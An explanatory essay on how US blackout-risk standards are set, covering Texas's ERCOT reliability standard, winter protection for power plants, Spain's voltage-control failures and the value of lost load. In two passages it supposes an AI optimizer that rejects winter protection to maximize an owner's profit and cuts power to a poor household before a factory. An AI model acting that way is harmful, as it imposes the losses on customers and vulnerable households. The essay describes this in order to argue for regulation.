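In the United States, the acceptable risk of blackouts depends on where people live. *Surprisingly, There Is No National Standard for Resource Adequacy*, by the energy research group RMI, explains that grid operators, state regulators, utilities or regional reliability bodies decide how to assess that risk. They have to balance customers' monthly bills against blackouts that most customers will rarely experience.

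Customers don't always want more reliability. When Texas was writing its new standard, a group of cities objected that it might be unattainable and that its benefits were unproven. According to Lloyd Gosselink's *Public Utility Commission Establishes the ERCOT Reliability Standard*, the commission largely agreed and adopted a less strict, more flexible version, which the law firm expects to save consumers money. The public can legitimately make that choice, since the same people pay the bills and sit through the blackouts. But the choice depends on estimates of rare losses, and the 2021 freeze showed that those estimates can be very wrong.

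The choice is harder to defend when one party keeps the savings and another bears the loss. Suppose winter protection for a power plant costs $2 million a year and would prevent one failure every ten years. Each failure costs the owner $10 million in lost sales and costs customers $100 million. The protection saves the owner only $1 million a year on average, so an AI system that maximizes the owner's expected profit will reject it. But it saves the owner and customers together $11 million a year. Making the system more cautious about the owner's profit might change the decision, but the system still wouldn't count the customers' losses.

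Regulators can close this gap by requiring the protection, paying for it or penalizing failure. FERC and NERC recommended making winter protection mandatory for Texas and its neighbors and giving plant owners an opportunity to recover the cost. In Spain, plants were required to control voltage but faced no penalty for failing to, and some did not do it properly. Power Magazine reports that the European panel urged regulators to monitor compliance and use financial incentives and penalties, though the panel's recommendations are voluntary.

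The value of lost load can obscure who is harmed by a blackout. If planners estimate it from what customers would pay to avoid losing power, they may assign a higher value to a factory than to a poor household that depends on electric heating. An optimizer using those values would cut off the household first. Grid operators can prevent this by protecting hospitals and other essential users and rotating cuts among the rest, but in 2021 some Texans went without power for as long as four days.
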